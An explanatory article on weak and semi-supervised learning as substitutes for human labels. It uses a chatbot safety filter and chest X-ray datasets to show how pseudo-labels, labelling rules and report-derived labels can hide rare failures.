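# Weak and Self-Supervised Learning as Substitutes for Human Labels

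## What labels do and what unlabelled data cannot show

Most machine learning systems that sort things into categories learn from labelled examples. A label is the correct answer for an example: "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, "spam" for an email, or "dangerous" for a request to a chatbot. People usually supply the labels, which makes them slow and expensive to collect. For some tasks, such as judging work beyond their own skill, people cannot label examples reliably. Weakly supervised and self-supervised methods use fewer human labels or none. They learn instead from hand-written rules, the raw data, a weaker model's outputs, the consistency of a model's own outputs, or judgments that a model makes from written principles.

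How fully a substitute can replace human labels depends on what the labels contribute. For example, a company that runs a chatbot may want a filter to stop dangerous requests before they reach the chatbot.

### The two jobs of a label

The company's developers need labels both to train the filter and to measure its performance. In training, they compare the filter's output on each request with the label and adjust the filter to bring the two closer. To measure performance, they run the finished filter on labelled requests kept out of training and count its errors. A cheap substitute for these labels may work tolerably for training and still be useless for measurement, because when the filter and the label disagree, either could be wrong. Measurement therefore requires trusted labels, which the developers take as correct because a competent person or a sound checker produced them. With enough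 trusted labels, the developers can also use statistical methods to put an upper bound on the failure rate.

The quantity to measure is risk. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey of theoretical results, write the risk of a rule *h* as

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

where *X* is an input, *Y* its true label, ℓ a loss that charges for mistakes, and E the average over the inputs that the system will meet. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is simply the failure rate. The true label *Y* stands inside the formula, so a pile of inputs without labels does not determine the risk of anything.

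A low average error rate can hide a serious failure. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests, of which 10,000 are dangerous. A filter that lets everything through is 99% accurate. Suppose also that 100 of the dangerous requests ask how to mix two particular garden products that together give off a poisonous gas, and that these 100 are among 200,000 ordinary questions about garden products. A filter that misses all 100 but makes no other errors has an error rate of only 0.01% and stops 99% of dangerous requests. The developers could change the loss to count each missed gas request as 10,000 errors, which would raise the filter's risk from 0.0001 to 1. But to calculate the new risk, they would have to know which requests those 100 are.

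The settings of machine learning differ in where the labels come from:

- In supervised learning, the developers label, say, 20,000 requests and train on those alone.
- In semi-supervised learning they label perhaps 300 and train on these together with the unlabelled log of a million.
- Weakly supervised learning covers any training on labels that are cheap but incomplete, coarse or often wrong. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* (2021) divides it in the same way, into incomplete, inexact and inaccurate supervision. A label on a whole conversation, when only one message in it is dangerous, is inexact. A label from a tired annotator is often inaccurate. Semi-supervised learning, on this scheme, is the incomplete kind.
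- Self-supervised learning builds its targets from the data. A model might learn to fill in a hidden word in each request, and in doing so it comes to represent similar requests in similar ways. Nothing in the hidden-word task marks a request as dangerous, so the developers still need some labels to turn such a model into a filter.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Unlabelled requests are nearly free, but they cannot make up for missing labels on their own, however many there are. A small constructed example shows why.

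Two imaginary worlds differ in one fact of chemistry. The two garden products give off a poisonous gas when mixed in the first world and do nothing in the second. People in both worlds type the same requests with the same frequencies, so the log looks the same in both, whether it holds a million requests or a billion. The right label for the 100 mixing requests is "dangerous" in the first world and "harmless" in the second. Any procedure that works only from the log must produce the same filter in both worlds, so the filter handles each mixing request wrongly in one of them. Its errors on these requests add up to 100 per million across the two worlds, so it makes at least 50 per million in at least one world.

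One trusted label on one mixing request would settle the matter. But the developers do not know where to look, and mixing requests make up one in 10,000. If they label requests at random, they need about 30,000 labels for a 95% chance of hitting even one. (A language model trained on chemistry textbooks might well supply the answer. In that case human knowledge has come in by another route, and the log has still contributed nothing to it.)

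Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, prove the general version: if every labelling of the inputs is possible, no amount of unlabelled data helps. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, show that unlabelled data can fail to improve the rate even when the possible labellings are restricted. They consider two worlds that have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in one small region, where the label is 1 with probability ½ + α in the first world and ½ − α in the second. If α is around 1/√ℓ, then ℓ labels are too few to tell the worlds apart reliably. The excess risk, meaning the error above that of the best available rule, can then shrink no faster than 1/√ℓ, even for a learner that knows the distribution of inputs exactly. Making the region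 smaller changes the constant factor but not the rate.

Knowing in advance which requests need labels does not help much in the worst case either. A company might, for example, want to sort only an archive of past requests. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz, 2016) shows that this task needs as many labels in the worst case, up to constants, as sorting future requests, even though it seems easier.

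### Assumptions that save labels

Every method that gains from unlabelled data therefore rules out some possible relationships between inputs and labels beforehand. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) states that in ordinary single-task learning, the inputs must carry some information about the labels, or a semi-supervised learner does no better than one that ignores the unlabelled data. Mey and Loog describe the usual forms of this link, all of which assume some measure of distance between inputs. For text, developers commonly get this measure from a model that turns each request into a point in space, with similar requests close together.

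The smoothness assumption is that two nearby inputs probably share a label. If an annotator marks a request to find someone selling stolen cards as dangerous, its close paraphrases can be given the same label without anyone reading them.

The cluster assumption is that inputs fall into groups and all the inputs in a group share one label. If the million requests form 50 such clusters, 50 labels, one in each cluster, would be enough to label the whole log. Mey and Loog report that under strong versions of the assumption, the excess risk falls exponentially with the number of labels *n*, compared with the standard rate of 1/√n. However, the amount of unlabelled data has to grow exponentially with *n*, because the error in locating the clusters shrinks much more slowly.

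A related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes lies where there are few inputs. For example, few inputs may fall between ordinary questions about medicines and requests for help making illegal drugs. The unlabelled log shows where that gap is, and a handful of labels is enough to identify the class on each side.

When inputs lie along a curved surface within a much larger space, the manifold assumption holds that inputs close together along the surface have similar labels. For example, small rewordings might turn a dangerous request from plain English into slang and then into code words. The first and last versions are far apart in a straight line, but the log contains the versions between them, so a learner can extend a label from one version to the next. Mey and Loog give a cleaner case, in which the two classes form two concentric spheres. Once unlabelled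 data have revealed the spheres, one label per sphere is enough, whereas a supervised learner needs more and more labels as the number of dimensions grows. Some authors use the same name for the weaker idea that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, with no claim about labels. Knowing the surface alone gives no advantage, since a supervised learner can adapt to it too.

Whether any such link exists may depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Mey and Loog summarise an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) that learning more about the inputs can help a learner work out how labels relate to them if the label causes the input, but not if the input causes the label. Diagnosis from symptoms is a good use for unlabelled data because the illness causes the symptoms. The filter only partly fits this pattern. A writer's bad intent shapes the wording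 of a request, but whether two products give off gas when mixed doesn't affect how an innocent gardener asks about them.

### A rare danger inside a harmless cluster

The 100 mixing requests break each of these assumptions, and they do so quietly, because the assumptions remain true of nearly everything else.

The nearest neighbours of a mixing request are harmless questions about mixing other garden products, so a method that assumes smoothness labels the request harmless too. The cluster as a whole is 99.95% harmless, so a method that gives each cluster one label also labels the request harmless. A method that places boundaries only in low-density regions cannot separate the 100 mixing requests from the rest, because the boundary would have to pass through a dense one. On the manifold, the step from a safe pair of products to the dangerous pair is one of the shortest, since only one product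 name changes.

Adding more ordinary labels helps slowly. If the developers label 300 requests drawn at random from the garden cluster, there is an 86% chance that none of them is a mixing request. If one does turn up, it is outvoted 299 to 1. A finer clustering might separate the 100 mixing requests, since they all name the same two products, but it would divide the garden questions into about 2,000 groups of that size, and each would need its own label.

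A method that places the boundary in a sparse region can fail even when the cluster assumption is exactly right. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál took inputs on a line from two bell curves, one for each class. When the curves have equal width and their centres are two standard deviations apart, their sum has a single peak. The best boundary is at that peak, so a method that looks for a sparse region will put it elsewhere. When one curve is wider, the sum has a dip, but the dip is not at the best boundary. By their figures, a cut at the dip gives an error of 0.21, against 0.17 for the best cut. In a more extreme example with differently shaped curves, the cut at the lowest density has twice the error of the best cut, while an ordinary supervised learner would do well with a small number of labels.

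### Pseudo-labelling

The simplest way to put such assumptions to work is to let the model label the data itself. Lee, in *Pseudo-Label*, proposed this for neural networks: take the class to which the network gives the highest probability and train on it as if it were the true label. That class is the pseudo-label. The procedure, as *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) lays it out, runs as follows:

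1. Train a model on the small labelled set.
2. Run it on every unlabelled example and record the most probable class and its probability.
3. Where the probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, add the example to the training set with that class as its label.
4. Train again on the enlarged set, and repeat.

Training a model on its own best guesses pushes it towards confident predictions. Lee points out that this favours decision boundaries in low-density regions, so developers who use the method assume, intentionally or not, that the boundaries between classes lie there.

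The first model's mistakes enter the training set as labels, so the next model learns them and does worse on similar examples. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that a naive version of pseudo-labelling overfits to its own wrong labels. They reduced the problem by training on blends of examples and keeping a minimum number of properly labelled examples in every training batch. With those changes, pseudo-labelling achieved the best results at the time on several standard image datasets. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become fewer, which is when people most want to use pseudo-labelling, and that better pseudo-labels in the early rounds improve the final model.

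The threshold in step 3 is the usual safeguard. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists three well-known designs: FixMatch keeps one fixed threshold, FlexMatch sets one for each class, and FreeMatch adapts the threshold during training. They work in practice, but *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes their theoretical justification as heuristic. A threshold also favours easy examples, a drawback that has little to do with wrong labels. In an experiment on photographs of clouds, *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) found that the pseudo-labels above a threshold of 0.95 were much more reliable than the rejected ones, but training on them brought only limited improvement. Few of these confident examples came from the mixed skies and look-alike cloud types on which the classifier was still making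 errors.

Both problems affect the mixing requests. The first filter has learned from 300 labels that garden questions are harmless, and it may well give a mixing request a 99% probability of being harmless because it resembles thousands of harmless requests. The request then clears the threshold and joins the training set with the other 99, so the second filter trains on 100 mixing requests confidently labelled harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would not have kept them out, because the filter's confidence reflects how typical a request looks, and these look typical.

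### How many labels unlabelled data can save

Ben-David and colleagues asked how much unlabelled data could help a learner in the worst case. They favoured the semi-supervised learner by assuming it knew the input distribution exactly, as if it had infinitely many unlabelled examples. They then counted the labels needed to bring the error within ε of the best possible rule's error with probability at least 1 − δ.

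Ben-David and colleagues' simplest case is a cut-off on a line. Suppose that each request has a severity score and that everything above some unknown score is dangerous. A supervised learner can put the cut-off at the highest score labelled "harmless". It needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels to reach an error of at most ε with confidence 1−δ. A learner given the distribution of scores can instead put the cut-off between the highest score labelled harmless and the lowest labelled dangerous, at the point that divides the traffic in that gap in half. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, the bounds are 300 labels for the first learner and 185 for the second, and the ratio approaches two as the required confidence rises. They also prove that for small errors no semi-supervised learner can use appreciably fewer than half as many labels as a supervised one.

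Stretching the scale where scores are crowded and squeezing it where they are sparse spreads any smooth distribution of scores evenly. A cut-off on the old scale is still a cut-off on the new one, so the learning problem is equally hard on both. This is true even when the scores form two clusters with a near-empty gap between them. The gap does not help in the worst case, because the true cut-off may lie inside a cluster. Ben-David and colleagues found that the gain from unlabelled data is similarly limited to a constant factor when labels are noisy, and they conjectured that such a limit holds for any family of rules.

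*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, by Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, later argued against the belief that the saving is marginal. According to Mey and Loog, the paper's results confirm the conjecture in a weaker form for families of rules with finite VC dimension, the usual measure of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in a family can label in every possible way, and the possible saving grows roughly in proportion to it. If the VC dimension is infinite, the conjecture fails, because a learner with enough unlabelled data can solve some problems that no supervised learner can solve from any finite number of labels. The noisy case with finite VC dimension was still open when Mey and Loog wrote.

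Golovnev and colleagues give an example in which knowing the distribution of inputs reduces the number of labels a learner needs. Each input has *n* yes-or-no features, and the label equals one of them. One feature is "yes" half of the time, and each of the others is "yes" in, say, 1% of cases. A learner that doesn't know this distribution needs a number of labels that grows with log *n*. A learner that knows it can identify the common feature and choose between two rules, one based on that feature and one based on any rare feature, so the number of labels it needs does not depend on *n*. Using any rare feature is reasonable when the goal is low average error, because two rare features disagree on less than 2% of inputs. But if the label is "dangerous" and the true feature is rare, the learner may choose the wrong rare feature and miss almost every dangerous request while staying within its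 error guarantee.

Göpfert and colleagues raise a practical objection to the most striking results, which let the supply of unlabelled data grow without limit from one problem to the next. They show that if the number of unlabelled examples is a fixed function of the number of labelled ones, a problem that supervised learning cannot solve stays unsolvable, because a supervised learner with more labels could discard some of them and imitate the semi-supervised one. Unlabelled data can still speed up learning on problems that are already learnable. In one case they construct, the more common of two inputs always has label 1 as its best answer, so the problem can be solved with unlabelled data alone. They also combine, in equal parts, a problem that unlabelled data solve with one where they don't help, and the combined problem is learned as slowly as the slower half. A filter faces much the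 same limit. Its log may make the obvious clusters very quick to learn, but the mixing requests will still take as many labels as before.

*Unlabeled data*, by Singh, Nowak and Zhu, identifies large classes of problems on which semi-supervised learning clearly outperforms supervised learning. Göpfert and colleagues explain that the gain arises when the gap between groups is too narrow to detect from the labelled examples but wide enough to detect from the unlabelled ones. In two dimensions, with 100 labelled and a million unlabelled points, such gaps are roughly 0.001 to 0.1 of the width of the space.

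The newest theory concerns which guarantees a learner can check from unlabelled data. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, consider *n* possible inputs of which all but √n have the same label. If every input is equally common, a learner that always predicts the majority label errs on about 1 in √n, and it needs only a single label to do this. With a million inputs, that is an error of around 0.1%. But if most requests come from the thousand exceptions, perhaps because attackers have found them, the same rule fails most of the time. An unlabelled sample on the order of √n can show whether the inputs are equally common, but not which ones are the exceptions, and the limit of √n exceptions is itself an assumption about labels. In a sequel, *Relatively Smart II*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) prove that a learner with quadratically more unlabelled examples and no extra labels can match the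 best guarantee checkable in this way, up to a constant factor in the error. That learner is impractical to compute, and they also show that any efficient learner of a broad general-purpose type needs many more labels.

### When more weak data make things worse

*Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* collects evidence that a model trained with extra unlabelled or badly labelled data can perform worse than one trained only on the few good labels, whereas in supervised learning more data normally help. One cause is an assumption that does not fit the data. Another is unlabelled data containing classes that the labelled set lacks, such as medical images of diseases the model is not meant to diagnose.

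In this literature, a method is "safe" if adding weak data never makes it perform worse than the plain supervised model. The paper presents two attempts at this. The first, SAFEW, trains several models on the weak data and combines their predictions, on the assumption that the truth is some weighted average of them. It selects the prediction that gains most over the supervised baseline under the least favourable weights. If the assumption holds, the result is never worse than the baseline. The second, DS3L, weights the unlabelled examples and adjusts those weights so that the trained model does well on the labelled set. It guarantees that the error on those labelled examples is no higher than the supervised model's.

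Neither guarantee covers the mixing requests. If all of SAFEW's models label them harmless, so does every weighted average, and the correct labels lie outside the set that the theorem covers. If DS3L's labelled set contains no mixing request, nothing in it penalises a weighting that gets them wrong. Some models that describe how inputs and labels arise together have a guarantee that needs no assumptions, but Mey and Loog note that it concerns likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the data, not accuracy. For a wide range of other models, the two-worlds problem returns, because there is always some labelling of the unlabelled examples under which the semi-supervised model does worse.

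The developers would need labels to test their assumption before relying on it, because it is a claim about how inputs relate to labels. Mey and Loog conjecture that such a test would probably need as many labels as learning a good classifier directly.

The usefulness of weak labels also depends heavily on whether their errors are independent or shared. Suppose that five annotators each mislabel 10% of requests. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five rely on the same out-of-date list of dangerous products, and the list gives the wrong label for 10% of requests, their errors are shared. The vote is then wrong 10% of the time, and adding fifty more annotators with the same list would not help. Similarly, a model trained on many requests can average out scattered mistakes, but if every request about one product is mislabelled, the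 model will learn the mistake as a rule, and more data will make it learn that rule better.

Pseudo-labels are prone to shared errors because one model produces them all. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in models that train on their own most frequent answer, where a common wrong answer becomes more common with each round. Agreement among sources can be used to estimate their accuracy without trusted labels, but only if something is known about how their errors depend on one another. The five annotators with the shared list agree perfectly on the garden products, but testing the mixture could show that they are all wrong.

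## Labelling rules and labels taken from radiology reports

An expert who doesn't have time to label a million requests may still be able to write down some of the rules she would use. One rule might mark a request as dangerous if it names a banned chemical, and another might mark it as harmless if it asks for a recipe. A computer can apply such rules to all the requests in minutes. But the rules will sometimes be wrong and often contradict one another, so the developers need to know how far to trust each one. A method called data programming estimates this from how often the rules agree, without any trusted labels.

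### From rules to a trained model

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Data Programming*. They call a rule a labelling function, which is a small program that reads an example and either votes for a label, +1 or −1, or abstains. In one illustration, the examples are mentions of a gene and a disease in scientific papers, and the label records whether the text presents the gene as a cause of the disease. One rule looks up the pair in an existing database and labels a few examples accurately. Another uses a rough pattern in the wording and labels many more examples, but less accurately.

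The work has three steps, which the same research group later built into a software system called Snorkel:

1. Experts write the rules, and the software runs them on every unlabelled example. This produces a table of votes, with a row for each example and a column for each rule.
2. A statistical "label model" estimates each rule's accuracy from the table alone. It then combines the votes in each row into a probability, such as an 85% chance that a request is dangerous.
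3. A final model, often a neural network, trains on the examples with these probabilities as labels, so that a doubtful label has less influence than a confident one.

The final model can classify examples on which every rule abstains. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe a sentence about a patient who developed a muscle disease after receiving magnesium. None of their 33 rules labelled it, but a network trained on the other sentences correctly classified it as a report of a harmful drug effect.

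In *Data Programming*, Ratner and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed set of rules, adding unlabelled examples can reduce the error at the same rate as adding hand-labelled ones. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because the rules bring in human knowledge and the theorem holds only under strong conditions. Two of these are that the label model describes the rules' errors correctly and that, given the votes on an example, nothing else about the example helps to predict its label. The 100 mixing requests break the second condition if no rule mentions the two products, because they then receive the same votes as thousands of harmless garden questions. In that case, the theorem does not apply.

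### Estimating accuracy from three rules

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to estimate the accuracy of as few as three rules from how often they agree. Let Y be the true label, +1 or −1, and let v1, v2 and v3 be the rules' votes. For simplicity, suppose that no rule abstains and that each rule errs equally often on both labels.

If a rule has accuracy p, the product of its vote and the true label is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The average of this product is

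a = E[vY] = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin flip. Nobody can calculate a directly, because Y is unknown. The product of two votes, however, is visible in the table: it is +1 when the rules agree and −1 when they disagree. Since Y² = 1, this product equals (v1Y)(v2Y). If the two rules' errors are independent given the true label, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

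M12 = E[v1v2] = a1a2

The other two pairs give M13 = a1a3 and M23 = a2a3. Multiplying M12 by M13 and dividing by M23 leaves a1², so

a1 = √(M12 M13 / M23)

Suppose the three rules have accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, so that a1 = 0.6, a2 = 0.4 and a3 = 0.2. The developers don't know these numbers, but in a large log they will find M12 = 0.24, M13 = 0.12 and M23 = 0.08. The formula gives a1 = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. The same calculation for the other two rules gives 70% and 60%.

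The three rules would agree with each other just as often if each were wrong as often as it is now right. The method therefore has to assume that the rules are, on average, better than chance.

Once the label model has the accuracies, it can weight the votes. The standard weight for an independent rule with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41 here. The best rule therefore outweighs the other two together, and the combined label is right 80% of the time. A majority vote would be right 78.8% of the time, so weighting gains little in this example.

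### Two copies of a poor rule

Now keep the 80% rule and replace the other two with two copies of a single 60% rule. The copies always agree, so M23 = 1. The good rule's average product with each copy is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The formula gives

a1 = √(0.12 × 0.12 / 1) = 0.12

which is an accuracy of 56%. For each copy it gives √(0.12 × 1 / 0.12) = 1, or 100%. The combined label now follows the copies on every example. It is right 60% of the time, and the label model treats it as certain.

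More unlabelled requests would not help, because these agreement figures are already exact. A better formula would not help either. When both labels are equally common, the table of votes would be the same if the copies were instead two perfect rules and the other rule were right only 56% of the time. The developers need information from outside the table to tell these two cases apart.

Snorkel's developers were aware of the problem. Ratner and colleagues describe ten rules. Five always vote together and are 50% accurate, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the first five to be 100% accurate and the other five to be 50% accurate.

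In *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) ran a similar test on real text, where the task was to tell professors' biographies from teachers'. They gave one rule the true labels, made another vote at random, and duplicated the random rule up to 2,000 times. They measured the final models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. Snorkel and the three-rule method both ended at about 0.5, even though one rule was always right. Their own system, WeaSEL, matched the 0.967 of a model trained directly on the true labels.

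WeaSEL trains two networks together. One takes the text and the rules' votes as input and sets how much weight each rule gets on that example. The other predicts the label from the text alone, and each network is trained to match the other's output. The votes of a rule that votes at random can't be predicted from the text, which is probably why the networks come to rely on the informative rule. An out-of-date list of dangerous products is a harder case because its mistakes depend on which products a request names. A network can learn to predict those mistakes from the text, so both networks could output the same wrong label.

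### Allowing for dependence between rules

Another remedy is to tell the label model which rules depend on each other. In the original version of data programming, experts could supply a graph marking pairs of rules as similar, for example, or marking one rule as a correction to another. Snorkel's early users struggled to do this by hand, so Ratner and colleagues added a procedure that looks for correlated pairs in the votes. They tried it on 125 rules that participants in a user study had written to find married couples in news articles. Many of the rules were likely to be redundant. With the correlations included, the pooled rules reached an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best single participant's rules. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found.)

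Such procedures cannot resolve the case of one good rule and two copies, because the votes fit both explanations equally well. They need enough other rules to make one explanation more plausible, and they can pick the wrong one. According to Rühling Cachay and colleagues, a badly specified set of dependencies can greatly reduce accuracy, and common practice is still to assume independence. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) instead puts a confidence interval around each combined label, so users can see which labels are doubtful.

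A small set of trusted labels is a simpler fix. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) reports that minor violations of independence did little harm in a search engine, but the engine's developers had fitted their label model to a small hand-labelled set. In the example with the copies, 100 trusted labels would very probably show that the good rule is right about 80% of the time and each copy of the poor rule about 60%. The label model would still count the poor rule twice, but the two copies would have a combined weight of about 0.81, compared with 1.39 for the good rule. The combined label would again be right 80% of the time.

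A rule about a rare danger has the opposite problem. A chemist who knows about the gas could write a rule that names the two garden products. It would label all 100 mixing requests correctly, but a small random set of trusted labels would probably include none of those requests, so it couldn't confirm the rule. If every other rule that votes on these requests votes "harmless", the chemist's rule disagrees with them every time, and a label model that scores rules by agreement will rate it as one of the worst. The developers would have to overrule the label model, and they would need to know that the chemist was right.

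### How much hand labelling the rules save

Labelling rules can save much of the work of hand labelling. In the user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than by hand labelling, and these models performed 45.5% better on average than those from seven hours of hand labelling. On four public datasets, models trained with Snorkel performed within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Users still needed a small labelled set to develop their rules and another to test the final model.

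The label model contributes only part of the benefit. Ratner and colleagues report that it improved results by an average of 5.81% over unweighted votes. In benchmarks by Rühling Cachay and colleagues, a network trained on simple majority votes beat the three-rule method on four of five datasets.

Critics have also asked whether the small labelled set would be enough without the rules. Earlier work found that training on just 50 correct labels matched or beat certain weak-supervision methods on many standard benchmarks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, argue that those benchmarks were too easy. They measured how many hand labels a model needs to match one that also uses the rules. On four of six older datasets, it needed fewer than 200. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories, it needed more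 than 1,000. For another task, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, a law student wrote the rules after looking at only 24 labelled examples. The model without rules never caught up on that task with up to 200 hand labels, which were all that were available.

### Chest X-ray labels from written reports

Hospitals hold large archives of chest X-rays together with radiologists' reports on them. Running text rules over the reports labels the images at very little cost. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) did this at the US National Institutes of Health for 108,948 images from 32,717 patients. They used two existing programs to find disease names and wrote their own grammatical rules to detect negation. For example, a report that the lungs are "clear of" three conditions should count as negative for all three. The dataset soon grew into ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images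 and labels for 14 conditions.

No human labels existed for these reports, so Wang and colleagues tested the method on 2,435 annotated reports from another hospital network. Precision was 0.90 and recall was 0.91. Only 22 of those reports mentioned a pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and can collapse it. The test compared the labels with the text of the reports, so it could not show whether the labels matched the images.

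In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, looked at 50 images for each label and accepted the label if the image could plausibly show the condition.

| Label | Precision on report text (Wang and colleagues) | Share confirmed in images (Oakden-Rayner) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 99% | 80% |
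| Nodule | 96% | 76% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% |

These figures come from one reader and small samples, and they do not count cases that the labels missed. But the cause of the emphysema result is clear. The word can mean a lung disease or air trapped under the skin, and 86% of the images with this label showed air under the skin. This is a shared error, because the same rule was applied throughout the archive. A model trained on these labels would learn to detect air under the skin and label it emphysema. It would also score well on test images labelled by the same rule. Oakden-Rayner warns that such failures can be silent for this reason.

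Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built *CheXpert*, a larger dataset of 224,316 images from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with a better set of labelling rules. Radiologists compiled the phrases to search for, and the rules could mark a finding as uncertain. An earlier rule treated "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative because of the word "exclude". On uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, the new rules had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.17 for the rules behind ChestX-ray14.

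The Stanford team trained its models on rule-made labels and evaluated them on labels from radiologists. Three radiologists labelled 200 studies from the images to help choose between models, and five others labelled 500 more for the final test. On that test, the best model outperformed all three radiologists in a comparison group on three of five conditions.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used the 500 test studies to measure how well a report can stand in for an image. It compared the labels that a radiologist gave after reading only the reports' summary sections with those that the five radiologists gave after looking only at the images. The average F1 score was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. Some of the gap came from the labelling instructions, which told the report reader to leave general categories blank when a more specific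 one applied. The way radiologists write reports also contributed. In 101 of the 500 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart and the report reader marked none. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. The report reader also marked some findings that the image readers did not. For example, a report might say that fluid had "decreased" since an earlier X-ray when too little remained for someone seeing only the new image to call it positive.

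Better text extraction cannot fix this, because the information is missing from the report or comes from outside the image. Jain and colleagues trained their own labeller to predict from a report what a radiologist would see in the image, using the output of an image model as its training signal. It agreed with the image readers better than the radiologist reading reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1. (Other researchers skip labels and train image models directly on pairs of X-rays and reports.)

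### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

The pneumothorax label in ChestX-ray14 is less accurate on images without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Overall, 90% of the labels were confirmed, which makes the label look like one of the best in the dataset, but only 60% were right among images without a drain. Oakden-Rayner found a drain in 80% of the images with this label. Many of these images showed no other sign of a pneumothorax, presumably because the treatment had worked.

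Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined what a model learns from such labels. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network that reproduced a well-known result on ChestX-ray14, and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

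Untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed it, and the overall score did not show this. The researchers call this problem hidden stratification. It occurs when a label covers several distinct groups of cases, nobody has recorded which case belongs to which group, and the largest group dominates the average.

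A later study, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), supports the explanation that networks use the drain as a cue. It found that models in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the image was labelled positive.

Text rules made the problem worse by giving treated and untreated patients the same label, but accurate labels do not prevent it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip fracture detection network trained on a high-quality hospital dataset. The network detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

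They compared three ways of finding hidden groups:

- Experts can list the important groups in advance and label each one in the test set. This works only for groups they think of.
- An expert can look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the drain problem came to light. A rare group may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.
- A clustering program can sort the test images by their internal representation in the network. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% in a cluster with few. On a dataset of arm X-rays, the same program failed to separate the groups in a useful way.

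*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore differences that don't affect its labels. A group that differs only in such ways may not form a cluster, so clustering could miss the 100 mixing requests if the filter has learned that product names don't matter in garden questions.

Newer models still have the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models that process both images and text can have good average accuracy and still fail badly on particular findings. Because ChestX-ray14's labels have known faults, the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

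### Language models as rule writers and report readers

Language models can now write labelling rules. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* that earlier systems tended to produce shallow rules based on particular words. Their system, EXPONA, uses a language model to write word-based rules and adds small classifiers that pick up wider patterns in the text. It then removes rules that seem unreliable or redundant. Across eleven text datasets, its rules voted on an average of 98.9% of examples, against 78.6% to 95.1% for other automatic systems. Final models trained on its labels had F1 scores 3% to 46% higher in relative terms. EXPONA still needs a small set of correct labels to train the classifiers and set their confidence thresholds.

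*Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) also found that some rules written by a language model gave the wrong label, and used a few labelled examples to repair them. In the same study, asking GPT-4o to label each example directly was the most accurate method on six of seven datasets. However, rules are cheaper to run on millions of examples, and people can inspect them.

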